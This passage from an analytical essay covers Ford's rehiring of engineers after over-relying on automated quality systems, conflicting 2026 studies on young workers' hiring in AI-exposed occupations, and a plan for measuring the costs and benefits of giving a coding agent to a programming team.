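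The executives did blame excessive reliance on technology. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, according to Brian Solis' *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Poon also said some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

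This explanation is plausible. A design requirement might specify how strong a hose connection must be, while an engineer who has worked on several generations of a car may remember which connections came loose and why. The outdated wiki behind one of Amazon's incidents is a similar case. But Ford has published nothing that separates the effects of AI, staff departures and ordinary design mistakes. It also reorganised its engineering, manufacturing, supply-chain and quality teams under Galhotra in 2023, so the hiring may not be the main reason for its recent improvement.

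Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of initial quality. It still uses AI, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants checking details such as hose and electrical connections. Recalls are slower to change. They were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and in 2025 the company set a record for the most recalls by a carmaker in one year. Galhotra calls these costs a lagging measure and could not say when they would start to fall. A company that relies on warranty costs to detect a loss of expertise may therefore find out years after the experts have left.

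### Hiring of young workers

Ford could recruit people who had learned their trade elsewhere. If many employers use AI for beginners' work, fewer such people may be available later, and no single employer will see this shortage in its own figures. Three studies from 2026 looked for early signs of it, and their findings seem to conflict.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

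Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris counted new permanent contracts. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. Hiring of young software developers and computer engineers fell by 42%. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for young people fell less in jobs that AI might replace than in jobs with little exposure to it.

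| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | People in full-time work | New permanent contracts | Hiring rate |
| From late 2022 to | June 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| More exposed jobs | −11% | −28.3% | 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | +10% | −7.5% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Hiring can fall sharply while employment barely changes, if fewer people leave. In France, the number of permanent contracts ending among young people also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. Suppose an employer with 100 young staff used to hire 20 a year and lose 20. With hiring down 28% and departures down 23%, it would hire about 14 and lose about 15, so its headcount would fall by about one. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports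 that total employment at the roughly 600 firms that used AI intensively had not fallen significantly compared with other firms.

A hiring rate can also hide a decline, because it divides new hires by the number of people employed. If hires fall from five to four while employment falls from 100 to 80, the rate stays at 5%. The Canadian age group also includes teenagers, whose jobs may have little to do with the office work that AI can do. Statistics Canada distinguished between exposed jobs where AI might replace people and those where it might help them, so its exposed group differs from the American and French ones.

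The data also come from different kinds of employer. The American sample includes only firms that stayed in the payroll company's records throughout. It over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Statistics Canada used a labour force survey, while the French economists combined administrative records of hiring with a survey of firms. French rules on ending permanent contracts may also encourage employers to cut hiring instead of dismissing people.

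None of the studies shows how much of the change AI caused. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* attributed an earlier version of the American gap to the sharp rise in interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a good answer. But they concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI. The French economists measured firms' AI use only in early 2026, although the differences in hiring had appeared much earlier. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, points to American tariffs, immigration and excessive hiring of programmers during the pandemic.

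The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had a harder time getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, while the rates at which workers lost or left jobs stayed about equal. That fits the American and French pattern better than Statistics Canada's result does. But the Bank measured the change from 2019, so generative AI can't explain all of it. The three studies are compatible with weaker hiring of beginners in some exposed occupations. An employer that wants to know whether it is contributing to this decline should record how many beginners it hires and trains, as well as its total headcount.

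### A measurement plan for one team

Suppose a company wants to give a coding agent to a team of 24 programmers. It should start measuring at least three months before anyone gets the tool, because METR's experience suggests that people may later refuse to work without it. The baseline should include how long requests take from start to release, how many faults reach users, and how many hours people spend on review and repairs.

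The company could then stagger the rollout, for example by drawing lots to divide the programmers into three groups of eight that start two months apart. If the first group goes from 10 finished changes a month to 13, while those still waiting go from 10 to 12, the tool's apparent effect is one change a month, not three. The other two could be due to an easier project or a quieter season. Drawing lots matters because the most productive programmers may otherwise start first, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied.

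Code review can distort this comparison. Suppose the eight programmers with the agent go from 10 changes a month each to 12, but the 16 without it fall from 10 to 9 because they have to review the extra code. The difference between the groups suggests a gain of three changes per person, yet the team still completes 240 changes a month, as many as before. The company should therefore also track the team's total and, ideally, form groups whose members review one another's work.

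A company that measures output in only one team can detect only large effects. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, in which companies gave an older coding assistant to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, they estimated that the assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, but the plausible range was still 6% to 46%. A company with several teams should combine their results before concluding that a small gain is real.

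To judge quality, an experienced programmer could review a random sample of finished changes from before and after adoption, without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The company should also record repairs in hours, since a stable percentage of faulty changes can still mean more work. Other departments need a simple way to log time that the team's software costs them, such as a support desk answering complaints. The monthly account might look like this, with invented figures except for the tool's price:

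| Effect | Hours |
|---|---|
| Time saved writing code | +600 |
| Extra review | −150 |
| Extra repairs | −80 |
| Extra work for other departments | −60 |
| Cost of the tool | −205 |
| Net gain | +105 |

In this example, the agent costs $856 a month per programmer, as it did at He and colleagues' company in April 2026, and an hour of a programmer's time costs $100. The agent therefore has to save each programmer about eight and a half hours a month to pay for itself. The company in the example would overestimate the gain nearly sixfold if it counted only the time saved writing code.

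The team should also take supervised tests without AI, like those that could reveal a loss of skill among endoscopists, before adoption and at intervals afterwards. The team's most experienced members should supply some of the faults used in the tests, because they know what has gone wrong before. If nobody else finds those faults, the company has a reason to arrange teaching before the experts leave.

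Finally, the company should agree in advance on a result that would stop the rollout. Once people like the tool and managers have announced its success, almost any bad result will seem excusable. Suppose long-term records show an average of ten serious failures a quarter. The company could decide to stop if there are 16 or more in the first full quarter after a group starts using the tool. If the tool made no difference, this rule would still stop the rollout about 5% of the time by chance. It would stop the rollout about 84% of the time if the tool doubled the failure rate, but only about 43% of the time if the tool raised the rate by half.

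A lower threshold would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. Checking repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 18% over four quarters, so the company should also set the number of checks in advance. It could set similar limits for the share of changes that nobody reviews and for scores on the tests taken without AI.

The company could stop the rollout without taking the agent away from everyone. It could delay the next group, require a person to review every change again, and look for the cause. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on adoption should have the authority to make that decision.
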